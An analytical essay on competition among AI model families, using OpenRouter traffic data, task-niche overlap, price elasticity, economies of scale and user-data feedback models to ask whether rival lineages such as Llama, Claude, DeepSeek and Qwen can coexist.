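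People and programs still downloaded Llama models heavily after Llama left the top ten on OpenRouter. From September 2025 to March 2026 they did so another 152 million times, or about 25 million times a month. That is nearly half as many downloads in six months as in the whole period before. Some of this is automatic traffic. But Llama's 11% share of new derivatives in February 2026 is harder to explain that way, because it means people were still choosing to build on Llama ten months after its last major release.

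Unlike a closed model, an open-weight model can remain available after its developer drops it. It therefore helps to separate three kinds of survival for open-weight families: copies exist, people run them, and somebody makes successors.

Almost every open-weight family passes the first test and will continue to do so at very little cost, so passing it is weak evidence of coexistence. Llama also clearly passes the second test in small models, though perhaps not in large hosted ones. Whether it passes the third depends on what counts as a successor. Muse Spark, the closed model that followed Llama 4, continues Meta's lineage, but developers who built products on Llama's weights can't download and retrain it, so for them the family has stopped. Rai reports that Meta released an open model again in the summer of 2026, so the stop may not be permanent.

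Other developers can also produce successors. DeepSeek trained Llama's 70-billion-parameter model on the output of its own R1, and the result, released under DeepSeek's name, had 4.6 million downloads by May 2026. Millions of people could in principle be using improved descendants of Llama long after Meta lost interest. However, these descendants start from a base model whose training data ends no later than 2024 or 2025, and adapting it takes effort that might achieve more on a newer base. Derivatives can keep an old family useful for particular jobs, but none has kept its family near the top.

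Mistral's position is nearly the reverse of Llama's. Its share of new derivatives is tiny, but the company still trains large models and published a trillion-parameter one in October 2026. One of its older small models had 58.7 million downloads by May, the fifth-highest total in its size class. If people stopped using all of Mistral's existing models, the company could try again with the next one. Meta could too, but Llama's remaining users can't make it do so.

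Continued development with some adoption seems the right test of whether rival lineages persist, because a family that nobody improves will lose users as the others get better. Old copies matter more for safety, because published weights stay available after the developer has moved on. Any dangerous capability or hidden flaw in them remains available too, and an old model might still serve as an independent check on newer ones.

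### The 30% "equilibrium"

In December 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues, who all work for either OpenRouter or Andreessen Horowitz, reported that open models had grown to about a third of OpenRouter's traffic. They wrote that "the equilibrium is currently reached at roughly 30%" and described a lasting division in which closed models offered the best quality and open ones were cheaper and easier to customise. Seven months later, the open share was probably more than twice as large.

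| Source | Date | Open share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Late 2025 | About 30% | All tokens on OpenRouter |
| Taboga | Week of 19 Jan 2026 | 38% at most | All tokens on OpenRouter |
| Taboga | Week of 20 Jul 2026 | 77% at most | All tokens on OpenRouter |
| Tunguz | Undated | 69.1% | Tokens from named models that he could class as open or closed |

Taboga measures the combined share of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which fell from 62% of tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. The remainder is an upper limit on the open share, because it includes closed models from other developers. Those other closed models had about 3% of traffic in the 2025 data. If that was still roughly true in July 2026, open models had more than 70%.

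Tunguz excludes traffic that his data don't assign to a named model. This could raise or lower the open share, depending on what that traffic was, so his 69.1% can't be compared directly with the 30%. The first and third rows of the table are comparable because both are shares of all OpenRouter tokens, and the difference between them is far too large for a few per cent of other closed models to explain.

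By Taboga's count, the four American developers' closed models had 64% of tokens in January 2025 and 62% a year later, which could easily have looked like an equilibrium. On the measure used earlier for rates of exclusion, all other models had a relative advantage over them of only about 0.1 per year during 2025. That advantage rose to about 3.4 per year in the next six months. Extrapolating the 2025 rate to July 2026 would have given a closed share of about 61%.

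But the open share wasn't really steady during 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues report that Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks, and that open models kept the share they gained with each big release. Both findings are reasons to expect more change. If 30% had been an equilibrium, the open share should have fallen back towards 30% after a successful release pushed it up.

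Lambert and Brand also describe an equilibrium in derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026, with Qwen holding 40% or more of new derivatives and growing slowly. By their own figures, however, Qwen had 69% in February 2026. A rise from 40% to 69% in nine months would require a relative advantage of about 1.6 per year. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that February, so the 69% may partly be a temporary jump. Only data from later months could show whether Qwen's share falls back.

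There is no better reason to treat the 77% share as settled. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 7.5 trillion tokens in January 2026 to 58 trillion in July. If every January customer had stayed and sent the same amount, their traffic would have been only 13% of the July total. The new share therefore mostly reflects traffic added since January, some of which may come from a small number of automated systems that could switch again just as quickly.

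Weekly traffic to the four American developers' closed models rose from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens in those six months, another case of losing share while growing. Taboga cites a study of mid-2025 prices in which closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, the closed models' 23% of July's tokens would have brought in about 71% of the money, down from 93% in January. Their real share of spending by the end of July was probably lower, since Kimi K3 costs far more than the open models of 2025.

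## Are lineages dividing the market by task?

On OpenRouter in 2025, people used the main lineages for quite different tasks. Most of Claude's traffic was programming, and most of DeepSeek's was roleplay. But the mix of tasks changed within months for several lineages, and DeepSeek's was completely different on a Chinese platform. Coding tools and character-chat sites seem to have more secure niches than the models they use.

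### Six task profiles

The table summarises how Aubakirova and colleagues break down each developer's 2025 OpenRouter tokens by task. The task labels begin in May. In roleplay, the user and the model act out a story, and the model usually plays one or more characters.

| Developer | Largest uses | Change during the period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, over 80% | Little |
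| xAI | Programming, often over 80% | More varied from late November |
| Qwen | Programming, 40–60% | Roleplay rose in September and October, then fell |
| OpenAI | Programming 29%, technology 29% | Science fell from over half to under 15% |
| Google | Translation, science, technology and general knowledge; programming about 18% | Programming's share fell |
| DeepSeek | Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, often over two-thirds | Programming rose slightly |

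The researchers couldn't see the prompts. OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of prompts and responses through a Google service that assigns topics to text and gives each topic a confidence score from 0 to 1. The study leaves out topics that scored below 0.5 and groups the rest into categories such as programming, roleplay and translation. The sample includes only customers who agreed to share data for lower prices.

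A 0.25% sample of a billion prompts contains 2.5 million, so chance errors should be small for the big lineages. The service reads only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, which is a worse problem. That is about 250 tokens, and programming requests routinely exceed 20,000. In a coding tool, the opening text is usually a set of standing instructions from the tool's maker. If a programmer asks the tool to draft a wedding speech, the request will probably count as programming. The profiles may therefore reflect the products that use each model more than what people asked for.

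The category names are also imprecise. About 65% of "technology" tokens concern intelligent assistants and productivity software, and 80% of "science" tokens concern machine learning and AI. Some questions about AI could count as either science or programming, so part of OpenAI's move out of science may reflect similar questions being labeled differently. The PDF edition of the study by Aubakirova and colleagues includes adult content in roleplay, where it makes up about 15% of the category, while the web edition lists it separately.

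Tunguz (2025) gives each developer's two largest uses in November 2025, and some of his figures disagree with the study's. He puts Claude at 60% programming, with roleplay second at 10%, which would mean programming and technology together made up at most 70%. For Qwen he gives 27% programming and 18% roleplay. The study omits unclassified tokens from most of its analysis, which would raise the other shares, but about a third of Qwen's tokens would have to be unclassified to raise 27% to 40%.

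### How much do the niches overlap?

A common measure of niche overlap in ecology takes the smaller of two competitors' shares for each task and adds these up:

overlap = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the fractions of each lineage's usage that go to task i. The overlap is 0 if the two lineages have no task in common and 1 if they divide their usage among tasks in the same proportions.

The published figures don't cover every task, so a worked example needs some assumptions.

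| Task | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60% (measured) | 10% (assumed) | 50% (midpoint of measured range) |
| Technology | 20% (inferred) | 5% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) |
| Roleplay and casual chat | 5% (assumed) | 67% (measured) | 15% (assumed) |
| Everything else | 15% (assumed) | 18% (assumed) | 25% (assumed) |

Claude's 20% for technology is the study's 80% minus Tunguz's 60% for programming, and the two sources may have counted differently.

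For Claude and DeepSeek, the overlap is 10 + 5 + 5 + 15 = 35%. For Claude and Qwen, it is 50 + 10 + 5 + 15 = 80%.

The first result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. If Claude's 80% and DeepSeek's 67% are right, their overlap must be between 20% and 53%, however the remaining usage divides among these four categories. The second result depends more on the source. The overlap between Claude and Qwen falls from 80% to 57% with Tunguz's November figures for Qwen and the same 10% for technology.

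If these overlaps were the competition coefficients in the Lotka–Volterra model, the weaker of Claude and DeepSeek could persist with more than 35% of the other's carrying capacity, while the weaker of Claude and Qwen would need more than 80%. But the overlap is only a rough guide to how strongly two lineages compete. Customers may use two models for programming without ever considering the other one, because it is too expensive or their employer forbids it. Models with different task profiles can also compete for the same monthly budget.

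The overlap also describes where lineages ended up, which depends partly on competition. Ecologists distinguish a species' fundamental niche, where it could live without competitors, from its realised niche, where it actually lives. DeepSeek's small share of programming in 2025 could mean that it was unsuited to the work, or that it was capable but customers preferred Claude. If they preferred Claude only slightly, a better or cheaper DeepSeek model could quickly increase the overlap.

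### Coding: a niche or just a lead?

A lineage's task profile doesn't show its share of the market for each task. Programming was 29% of OpenAI's tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025, but OpenAI had only about 8% of programming spending there. Anthropic had more than 60% for most of the year, and Google had about 15%. Those three shares alone put the HHI for programming at about 3,900, so the effective number of developers was at most 2.6.

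These figures favour Anthropic in two ways. Claude cost more than most alternatives, so its share of programming tokens was probably smaller than its share of spending. Aubakirova and colleagues also leave out xAI, because it gave its coding model away for part of the period. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* for a week in early 2026 put that model, Grok Code Fast 1, third with 504 billion tokens and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first with 739 billion. Both totals cover all tasks.

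In the week of 17 November 2025, Anthropic's share of programming spending fell below 60% for the first time. OpenAI's share had risen from about 2% in July, and MiniMax was gaining quickly.

On 13 February 2026 MiniMax released M2.5, a model designed for agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* reports that by the end of the month M2.5 was handling 2.45 trillion tokens a week, more than any other model on OpenRouter. Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 came next. These totals also cover all tasks, but they probably include a lot of coding. Programming already accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's tokens, and OpenRouter's chief operating officer said American companies were using Chinese open models disproportionately for agents.

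M2.5 cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. A customer might accept somewhat worse code at that price. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and, according to its chief executive, saved millions. The article also cites an American government estimate that Chinese models were about eight months behind the leading American ones, so Lindy seems to have decided it didn't need the best model.

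By the week beginning 19 October 2026, OpenRouter was sending 26.5% of its text requests to DeepSeek and 5.5% to Anthropic. But users appear to have spent more on Claude Opus 5.5 than on V4.1 Flash 1017, the most-used DeepSeek model. In one week of late October, the DeepSeek model handled 35.4 trillion tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 handled 8.2 trillion. At the November prices listed in OpenRouter's *Best AI Models for Coding, Ranked by Real Usage*, and with 15 input tokens for every output token (roughly the average in late 2025), the Claude tokens would have cost about $41 million and the DeepSeek tokens about $2.3 million. Discounts for repeated input would change both amounts, but probably not enough to reverse the order.

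Anthropic could therefore have kept much of the money in coding while losing most of the volume. It has a niche only if something keeps customers with Claude when a rival is equally good, or brings them back after they leave. If customers stay because expensive coding work needs the best available model, that work will go to whichever lineage has that model, and the lead changes too often for this to protect Claude.

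User retention gives limited support for such a niche. Of the OpenRouter users who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, about 40% were still using it five months later, a much higher rate than for users who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these early users had found the first model to solve an important problem for them, then built their systems around it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about the same proportion of the users who started with it in June, and Google's share of programming spending was only a quarter of Anthropic's. The reason early users stay therefore doesn't seem to be specific to coding or to Claude.

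The pattern is similar in coding tools. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion, and OpenAI said in March that Codex had more than two million weekly users. Revenue and users aren't comparable, so these figures can't show which tool was ahead, but they do show that Claude's early lead in coding didn't keep GPT out. In Cursor, Claude was apparently well ahead of GPT in August 2026, though it also competed with Cursor's own Composer 2.

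A programmer can even use Claude Code with a model other than Claude, because the tool sends requests in Anthropic's format and companies that host other models can accept that format. In late 2025, Li, He and colleagues tested 18 companies that host open models, mostly for customers in China (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). On average, 3.6 of them offered each model through an interface compatible with Anthropic's. For Kimi K2 Thinking, half of the hosts did. They likely did this partly to attract customers who already used tools made for Claude. Claude Code was also among the most active apps on OpenRouter in early 2026.

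Claude has led paid coding work for a long time by this market's standards, but cheaper models took much of the volume within a few months. Claude also hasn't yet had to regain the lead in coding after losing it, which would be a harder test.

### Can a search specialist survive?

Perplexity, which started in 2022, specialises in searching the web and writing answers with links to its sources. For a while general chatbots did this badly or not at all. Then in May 2024 Google began placing AI-written answers above its American search results, and OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT that October.

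Perplexity is still operating, but Momentic's figures imply that it had less than 2% of chatbot visits in October 2026.

Visits may understate how far ahead the generalists are in search. Perplexity's chief executive said it answered 780 million queries in May 2025, or about 25 million a day. OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that by July people were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day. About 24% of these, or over 600 million a day, were requests for information, although ChatGPT probably answered many of them without searching the web. Google said earlier that year that it handled more than five trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day, and it can put an AI answer above the results of any of them without the user choosing an AI product.

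The generalists could copy Perplexity's main function because most of it is software around a model. The software turns a question into search terms, fetches pages, and gives the model the relevant passages to summarise. Once ChatGPT can do this, its users have little reason to open another site unless they think Perplexity's answers are clearly better. Perplexity also buys access to models from its competitors, which makes it hard to undercut them on price.

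Perplexity could still survive with a small share if some customers want something the large companies don't offer, such as a choice of models in one place. An independent search service might also appeal to people who don't trust Google to rank answers that compete with its advertising. But OpenAI and Google could add new search features, so Perplexity would have to keep finding new advantages.

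Whether Perplexity survives makes little difference to the number of lineages. If it closed, its users would probably move to ChatGPT or Gemini, and the models that had answered their questions would still exist. A search specialist with its own lineage would be a better test of whether lineages are dividing the market by task, but the companies with the largest search products already have general-purpose models.

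### Companions and characters

Character.AI is a site where people talk to invented or imitated characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021, and the company trained its own models. In August 2024 Google paid to license its technology and hired both founders and part of the research team. Character.AI said it would use more models from other developers. It has since largely stopped training large models from scratch and adapts open-weight ones instead.

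Character.AI gave up the model lineage that had made it a competitor to GPT and Claude, but people could still talk to the same characters. Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept similarly reduced the number of lineages, but Character.AI kept its audience, which now adds to the use of open-weight families.

Replika, an app that gives each user a single AI companion, has had a similar separation for longer. It launched in 2017 and has at different times used an adapted version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and models based on the older, openly available GPT-2. When Replika restricted erotic conversation in February 2023, many users complained that their companion had become a different person, and the company soon restored the old behaviour for existing customers. The users who complained were attached to how the companion behaved, and most would have had no way to tell which developer's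 model was underneath.

General chatbots are entering the companion market too. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to Grok. OpenAI's study classified only 0.4% of ChatGPT messages as games and roleplay and 1.9% as relationships and personal reflection. But ChatGPT receives 2.6 billion messages a day, so the two categories together make up about 60 million of them, and ChatGPT could be a large competitor to companion apps without specialising in companionship.

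Roleplay is also one of the largest uses of OpenRouter, and the mix of models used for it changed quickly. In May 2025, closed models handled about 70% of roleplay tokens, open models from outside China 22%, and Chinese open models 8%. By autumn, the closed models' share had fallen to about 42%. Over those six months, open models had a relative advantage of more than 2 per year, enough to turn an even split into 90:10 in about a year.

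It's less clear which open lineages gained. Aubakirova and colleagues say that non-Chinese open models reached 43%, which would leave about 15% for Chinese ones, but the caption of their chart describes an even split between the two. Classifying models by country also obscures their lineage. TNG, a German company, merges DeepSeek models into new ones, which are counted as Western. Its models handled over a trillion tokens in the year to November 2025.

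Seven of the top twenty apps in OpenRouter's rankings from early 2026 are for character chat and roleplay. Together they used about 83 billion tokens in the period shown, while five coding tools used about 217 billion. OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings* describes Janitor AI, the largest of the roleplay apps, as a platform where people create and chat with custom characters. Users can run those characters on models from many developers, so someone who switches from a closed model to DeepSeek can keep the same characters, stories and website.

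A product niche is different from a model niche. Janitor AI has a product niche if people keep coming back to its characters even when other sites use equally good models. DeepSeek has a model niche only if roleplayers keep choosing it when they could select another model from the same menu. A product niche can be very stable while the models underneath replace one another every few months, so it wouldn't help any particular lineage survive.

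### Do the differences last?

If the AI market is stably partitioned, as the second of the four hypotheses holds, specialisation by task should be strong and lasting. Task labels from May to November 2025 cover too short a period to establish this, and several task profiles changed considerably even in those months. Claude's was the steadiest. OpenAI's shifted from mainly science to mainly programming and technology, and closed models lost their majority in roleplay.

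The profiles also depend heavily on where researchers measure them. Li and colleagues examined the tasks that customers of AI Ping, a service similar to OpenRouter, gave to open models in the last quarter of 2025. About nine-tenths of AI Ping's requests came from within China. Customers used DeepSeek mainly for translating and explaining knowledge and for technology development, Qwen mainly for professional services, and MiniMax mainly for creative writing.

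People therefore used DeepSeek mostly for roleplay on OpenRouter and mostly for work on AI Ping in the same quarter. The two platforms' classifications use different categories, and AI Ping has task labels for only part of its traffic, but different labels alone seem unlikely to explain the difference. OpenRouter has an unusual concentration of roleplayers, who like having many models in one place and may expect more privacy than on a developer's own site. In China, a company might choose DeepSeek for ordinary work because American models aren't available.

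OpenAI's traffic also varies by channel. Programming was 29% of its tokens on OpenRouter but about 4% of messages in ChatGPT. Some of that difference comes from counting tokens rather than messages, since programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. At that ratio, programming would be at most about 15% of ChatGPT's tokens. The rest of the difference presumably comes from who uses each service rather than from how well GPT suits programming.

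OpenRouter's 2026 rankings don't establish that the niches have disappeared, even though the same models lead in different tasks. In mid-November, its list of the most-used coding models and its *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* had the same top three: two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Tencent's Hy4. But Hy4's weekly total was 19.2 trillion tokens on one list and 18.9 trillion on the other, and other models' totals matched almost as closely, so each list apparently counts a model's entire traffic, whatever people used it for. The lists show that OpenRouter considers the same models suitable for both tasks, but not that people use them equally for both.

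In nature, specialisation tends to last when being good at one thing makes an animal worse at another. For example, a beak that cracks hard seeds may be bad at catching insects. These trade-offs seem fairly weak for language models. Training a model to write code doesn't prevent it from playing a character, and a large general-purpose model usually improves at both with each generation. Where there is a trade-off, as between a fast model and one that thinks for longer, the developer can release two models, so a lineage can cover several niches in a way that a species can't.

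### Capability, price, rules and distribution

A difference in task profile can have several causes, and some are much easier for a competitor to remove than others.

Claude's large share of programming in 2025 is the pattern most likely to reflect a difference in capability. Customers used Claude Sonnet 4 heavily even though it cost about $1.94 per million tokens and DeepSeek V3 cost about $0.39. They must have thought Claude was better for something, though reputation and existing contracts may also have helped. The advantage would last as long as Anthropic stayed ahead in coding or customers believed it was ahead.

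Price seems to be the main reason that open models gained so much agent traffic in 2026. Aubakirova and colleagues found that across models on OpenRouter in 2025, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use, which they take as a sign that customers aren't very sensitive to price. But cheaper models also tend to be worse, which would hide the effect of price in this comparison. Customers could ignore a small saving on a much weaker model and still switch to a nearly equal one that cost a twentieth as much.

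Content rules probably matter most in roleplay. Closed developers restrict sexual and violent material, while anyone can adapt an open-weight model to produce it or use a host that doesn't filter it. This gives open models an advantage that has little to do with their intelligence. The advantage could vanish if OpenAI or Google loosened its rules for adults, or grow if they tightened them. Product companies also face pressure to restrict roleplay. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, after lawsuits from parents.

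Distribution can change the mix of tasks a lineage is used for faster than any other factor. xAI's traffic on OpenRouter was overwhelmingly programming until late November 2025, when some consumer applications began offering its model, Grok, for free. Within weeks, technology, roleplay and academic questions took a much larger share as the same model reached different people.

The GPT lineage, which used to be expensive, has already entered the low-price niche. In November 2026, GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheap model for high-volume work, cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, the same output price as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017. Luna handled 9 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of late October, more than Claude Opus 5.5 did. If only low prices protected the Chinese open models from GPT, those models now have little protection.

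## What pushes customers toward one supplier, and what keeps them spread out?

Most of the forces that keep AI customers spread among several suppliers only slow a leader down. Switching costs, market growth and bundling protect lineages that have plenty of customers, but do little for a lineage that has lost most of them. Separate national markets and buyers who want a second supplier help lineages with few customers, but would probably sustain only a few such lineages. Economies of scale and learning from users push towards a single winner, but so far neither has been strong enough to produce one.

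### Costs that favour size

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve all the customers more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs the same whether it has ten customers or ten million, and each further request costs little to answer. If F is the cost of training, Q the amount of use and c the cost of serving one unit, then:

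average cost = F/Q + c

Suppose training costs $700 million, the earlier estimate for Grok 4's final run, and serving a million tokens costs $1. A developer that sells 2,000 trillion tokens has an average cost of $1.35 per million, while a rival with a tenth of the sales averages $4.50. At a price of $2 per million, the larger developer would make a profit and the smaller one would lose money.

Vipra and Korinek add several other advantages. A company that has trained one large model can make others for related uses more cheaply than separate companies could (economies of scope). Early leaders also have a head start with customers, and newcomers have to compete for scarce chips, data and researchers. A developer can also integrate vertically, by owning its suppliers or the products that use its models, and then favour its own model in those businesses. SpaceX gained that opportunity when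 it bought Cursor.

They expected fierce competition behind the frontier and allowed that a few firms might share the frontier itself, which is roughly what happened. The number of firms a market can support depends on its size as well as on fixed costs. If keeping up with the frontier costs $3 billion a year and a developer keeps half its revenue after serving costs, it needs $6 billion in sales to break even. That is 20% of a $30 billion market but 3% of a $200 billion one. Growth therefore makes room for more lineages, unless the cost of keeping up rises just as fast.

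### Industries that start crowded

The economist Steven Klepper studied industries that began with many small firms and ended with a few large ones. More than 200 companies made cars in the United States around 1910, and fewer than ten were left by the early 1940s, although Americans were buying far more cars by then. The tyre and television industries went through similar shakeouts.

In Klepper's explanation, research that saves a dollar per unit is worth a million dollars to a firm that makes a million units, but only a thousand dollars to a firm that makes a thousand. Large firms therefore do more research, which lowers their costs and helps them grow further. Early on, prices are high enough for small newcomers to stay in business. As prices fall, newcomers stop arriving, and then the smaller and less capable firms leave. The usual result is an oligopoly rather than a monopoly.

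The same reasoning applies to AI. A change that makes a model 10% cheaper to run is worth ten times as much to a supplier with ten times the traffic. There are also signs that new closed developers have stopped arriving. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counts the developers whose models have appeared on OpenRouter. The number with closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025. The total rose from 43 to 85 over the whole year, almost entirely because of developers with open models.

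In Klepper's account, entry nearly stops before the number of firms falls, so closed developers might be near the start of a shakeout while open ones are still in the crowded phase. These counts can't reveal whether a shakeout has begun, because they include every developer that has ever appeared on OpenRouter and so never fall. Many of the open developers also adapt other people's models, which costs far less than training frontier models.

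### Learning from users

Developers can also learn from how people use their models. A programmer who accepts one suggestion and rewrites another gives the developer evidence about which was better. If a better model attracts more users, who provide more evidence, a small lead could grow by itself.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models this feedback loop mathematically and finds a threshold. Equal competitors can remain equal if old data lose their value quickly enough. Once learning from new data outpaces that decay, an even split becomes unstable and the market moves towards one winner, even if nobody blocks entry or sells below cost.

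A simplified version for two lineages, which is not Zhang and Zhang's own model, shows what the threshold depends on. Let q be the lead in quality that lineage A has over lineage B because of user data, and let s be A's share of usage:

dq/dt = λ(2s − 1) − δq

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−βq))

Here λ is how many points of quality a lineage with all the users would gain each year over a rival with none, δ is the rate at which an advantage from old data fades, and β is how strongly customers respond to quality. When the two lineages are nearly level, 2s − 1 is about βq/2, so a small lead grows if λβ/2 > δ and fades if λβ/2 < δ.

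Suppose δ is 2 per year, so that an advantage halves in about four months, and β is 0.5, so that a one-point lead gives A 62% of usage. If λ is 4, λβ/2 is 1, which is less than δ, and every lead fades. If λ is 10, λβ/2 is 2.5, which is more than δ, and a small lead for A grows until its share levels off at about 86% of the market.

Testing the condition on real lineages requires measuring all three quantities. A developer could estimate λ by training two copies of a model that differ only in how much user data they learn from, and δ by measuring how much worse a model gets when older data is left out. Estimating β requires changes in quality that don't coincide with changes in price or distribution. Developers have little reason to publish any of these estimates. Zhang and Zhang run a calibrated simulation, but it contains only the mechanisms in their theory, so it works out the consequences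 of their assumptions without testing them against the market.

Market evidence so far counts against a strong feedback loop in consumer chat, in which more users give a company more data to improve its model. ChatGPT had nearly all the users in early 2023, and presumably the most conversations to learn from, yet it later lost share to Gemini and Claude. The loop could be stronger for coding agents, because code that passes or fails its tests gives a clearer signal than a conversation does.

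Imitation weakens the loop. If each lineage can copy a fraction φ of what its rival has learned, the market tips when λ(1 − φ)β/2 > δ. In the example with λ = 10, copying half of a rival's gains lowers the left side from 2.5 to 1.25, and the even split becomes stable again.

Nobody knows how large φ is, but there are reasons to think copying has become harder. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* explains that a developer could once learn most of what it needed from a rival model's answers. In coding agents, the valuable parts are now the training environments and their prompts, which are easier to hide than a model's answers.

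Another problem with copying answers, according to Taboga, is that the copy learns what the original model does in the situations the original encounters, but not how to recover from the copy's own mistakes. If the copy has an independent chance ε of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. If ε is 1%, that is about 10% over ten steps and 87% over 200. Even so, when Kimi K3 was released, it came second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. Either copying still works well or Moonshot no longer needs it much.

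### Using several suppliers

A newcomer can win customers more easily if they are willing to use several products at once, which economists call multi-homing, because they don't have to leave their current supplier. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of AI assistants in late 2025 and found that 82.4% had actively used at least two in the previous six months, with an average of 2.8.

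That percentage comes from only 170 people and doesn't show how much they used each assistant. The researchers found them mainly through Reddit communities and professional networks. About half were developers or students, and nearly 80% used AI every day.

The survey's conclusion that switching costs are negligible seems too strong. Respondents who started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who came to it from a competitor. Habit may explain some of that gap, although people who have already left one assistant may simply be harder to please.

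Large companies often use several suppliers too. In an Andreessen Horowitz survey of 100 executives, 81% of companies used three or more model families in January 2026, up from 68% in mid-2025 (cited in Costa, 2026, *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*). Costa thinks this will last because different models are best at different tasks. For example, the legal AI company Harvey originally used only OpenAI's models. It added Anthropic's and Google's after running its own tests, in which Gemini was strongest at drafting and OpenAI's o3 was strongest at pre-trial analysis.

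But the 81% includes companies that were only testing a model. Costa also counts the American government's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An agency could license all three for $2.47 ($1 each for OpenAI and Anthropic, and $0.47 for Google), so the agreements show how badly the suppliers wanted government users more than how much agencies wanted three suppliers.

Usage records suggest that second suppliers don't get much work. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), a preliminary paper, reported that apps on OpenRouter commonly used more than one model. The study that replaced it, by Demirer and colleagues, found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still put over 90% of their usage on a single model. Demirer and colleagues think firms were mostly experimenting.

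Even those figures probably overstate the use of rival lineages. The study's firm-level records come from Microsoft Azure, where OpenAI supplied most of the closed models at the time. The records also count models rather than lineages, so a firm that used a large GPT model and a small one would count as multi-homing.

### Staying and leaving

Costa also cites a November 2025 Menlo Ventures survey of about 500 American business decision-makers. Only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already used. According to Taboga, a company that leaves a supplier has to rebuild saved conversations, permissions for coding tools, links to other software, and tests it has tuned to one model's behaviour.

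Menlo estimates, however, that Anthropic's share of business spending on models rose from 24% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. With so little switching, much of that gain must have come from new spending, or from companies that added Claude without dropping GPT. Total business spending on generative AI, including applications, grew from $11.5 billion to $37 billion over the same period, so more than two-thirds of the 2025 total was new. A supplier could therefore keep almost all its old customers and still lose a lot of share.

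OpenRouter's users appear to leave much faster. Aubakirova and colleagues group users into cohorts by the month they first used a model, then count how many return to it in later months. The best cohorts of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the 40% retention at month five mentioned earlier, which works out to losing about 17% of the remaining users each month. If that rate continued, 11% would be left after a year.

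The results may differ from Menlo's survey mostly because the two studies define leaving differently. A customer who moves from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaves the Sonnet 4 cohort but would be counted in Menlo's 66%. The retention figure also ignores how much customers use the model, so a customer who sends nearly all their work elsewhere and makes one request to Sonnet 4 in the fifth month still counts as retained.

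Aubakirova and colleagues also found a loyal group of early GPT-4o mini users, who started in July 2024, but no such group for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick. They explain this by arguing that users stay with the first model to solve an important problem for them. That is plausible but partly circular, because they identify the groups that found a good fit by looking at which ones stayed. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to the model.

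In several of DeepSeek's cohorts, by contrast, retention fell and then rose again. For example, some people who first used R1 in April 2025 left and came back around the third month. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had tried alternatives and decided DeepSeek suited them better. This resembles, on a small scale, the recovery that stable coexistence requires. But it happened while DeepSeek was the largest open family on OpenRouter, so it doesn't show what would happen if DeepSeek became rare.

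### How much does price matter?

Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. That figure is based on the slope of a line drawn through a chart in which each point is a different model. Because the line compares cheap models with expensive ones, rather than the same model before and after its price fell, it can't show what a price cut would do to usage.

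Such a line can greatly understate how much price affects usage. Suppose a model's usage is proportional to its quality divided by its price, so a 10% price cut raises usage by 11%. Model A costs $0.40 per million tokens. Model B costs $2, but customers would use it 4.5 times as much as A if the prices were equal. Because B's price is five times as high, A gets 1.11 times as much usage as B (5/4.5). A line through those two points implies that a 10% price cut raises usage by only 0.7%, about a sixteenth of the true effect.

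Demirer and colleagues better isolate the effect of price by comparing companies that host the same open model, so the model's quality is identical. They use daily changes in each host's price to measure how customers respond. Their preferred estimate is an elasticity just above one, meaning a 10% price cut goes with roughly 11% more use of that host's version.

That estimate isn't purely causal either, because hosts may change their prices in response to demand. It also measures an unusually easy switch, since OpenRouter can automatically send requests to a cheaper host of the same model. Moving from Claude to DeepSeek takes more work and may produce different results. So neither estimate shows how many customers a lineage would gain by cutting its prices.

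In 2025, large price differences between lineages left most customers where they were. The mid-2025 prices that Taboga cites come from a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. According to MIT Sloan's account of it, closed models handled nearly 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, even though open models reached about 90% of their performance on release and cost 87% less to run. (Taboga describes closed models as about six times as expensive, but the prices he quotes make it eight.)

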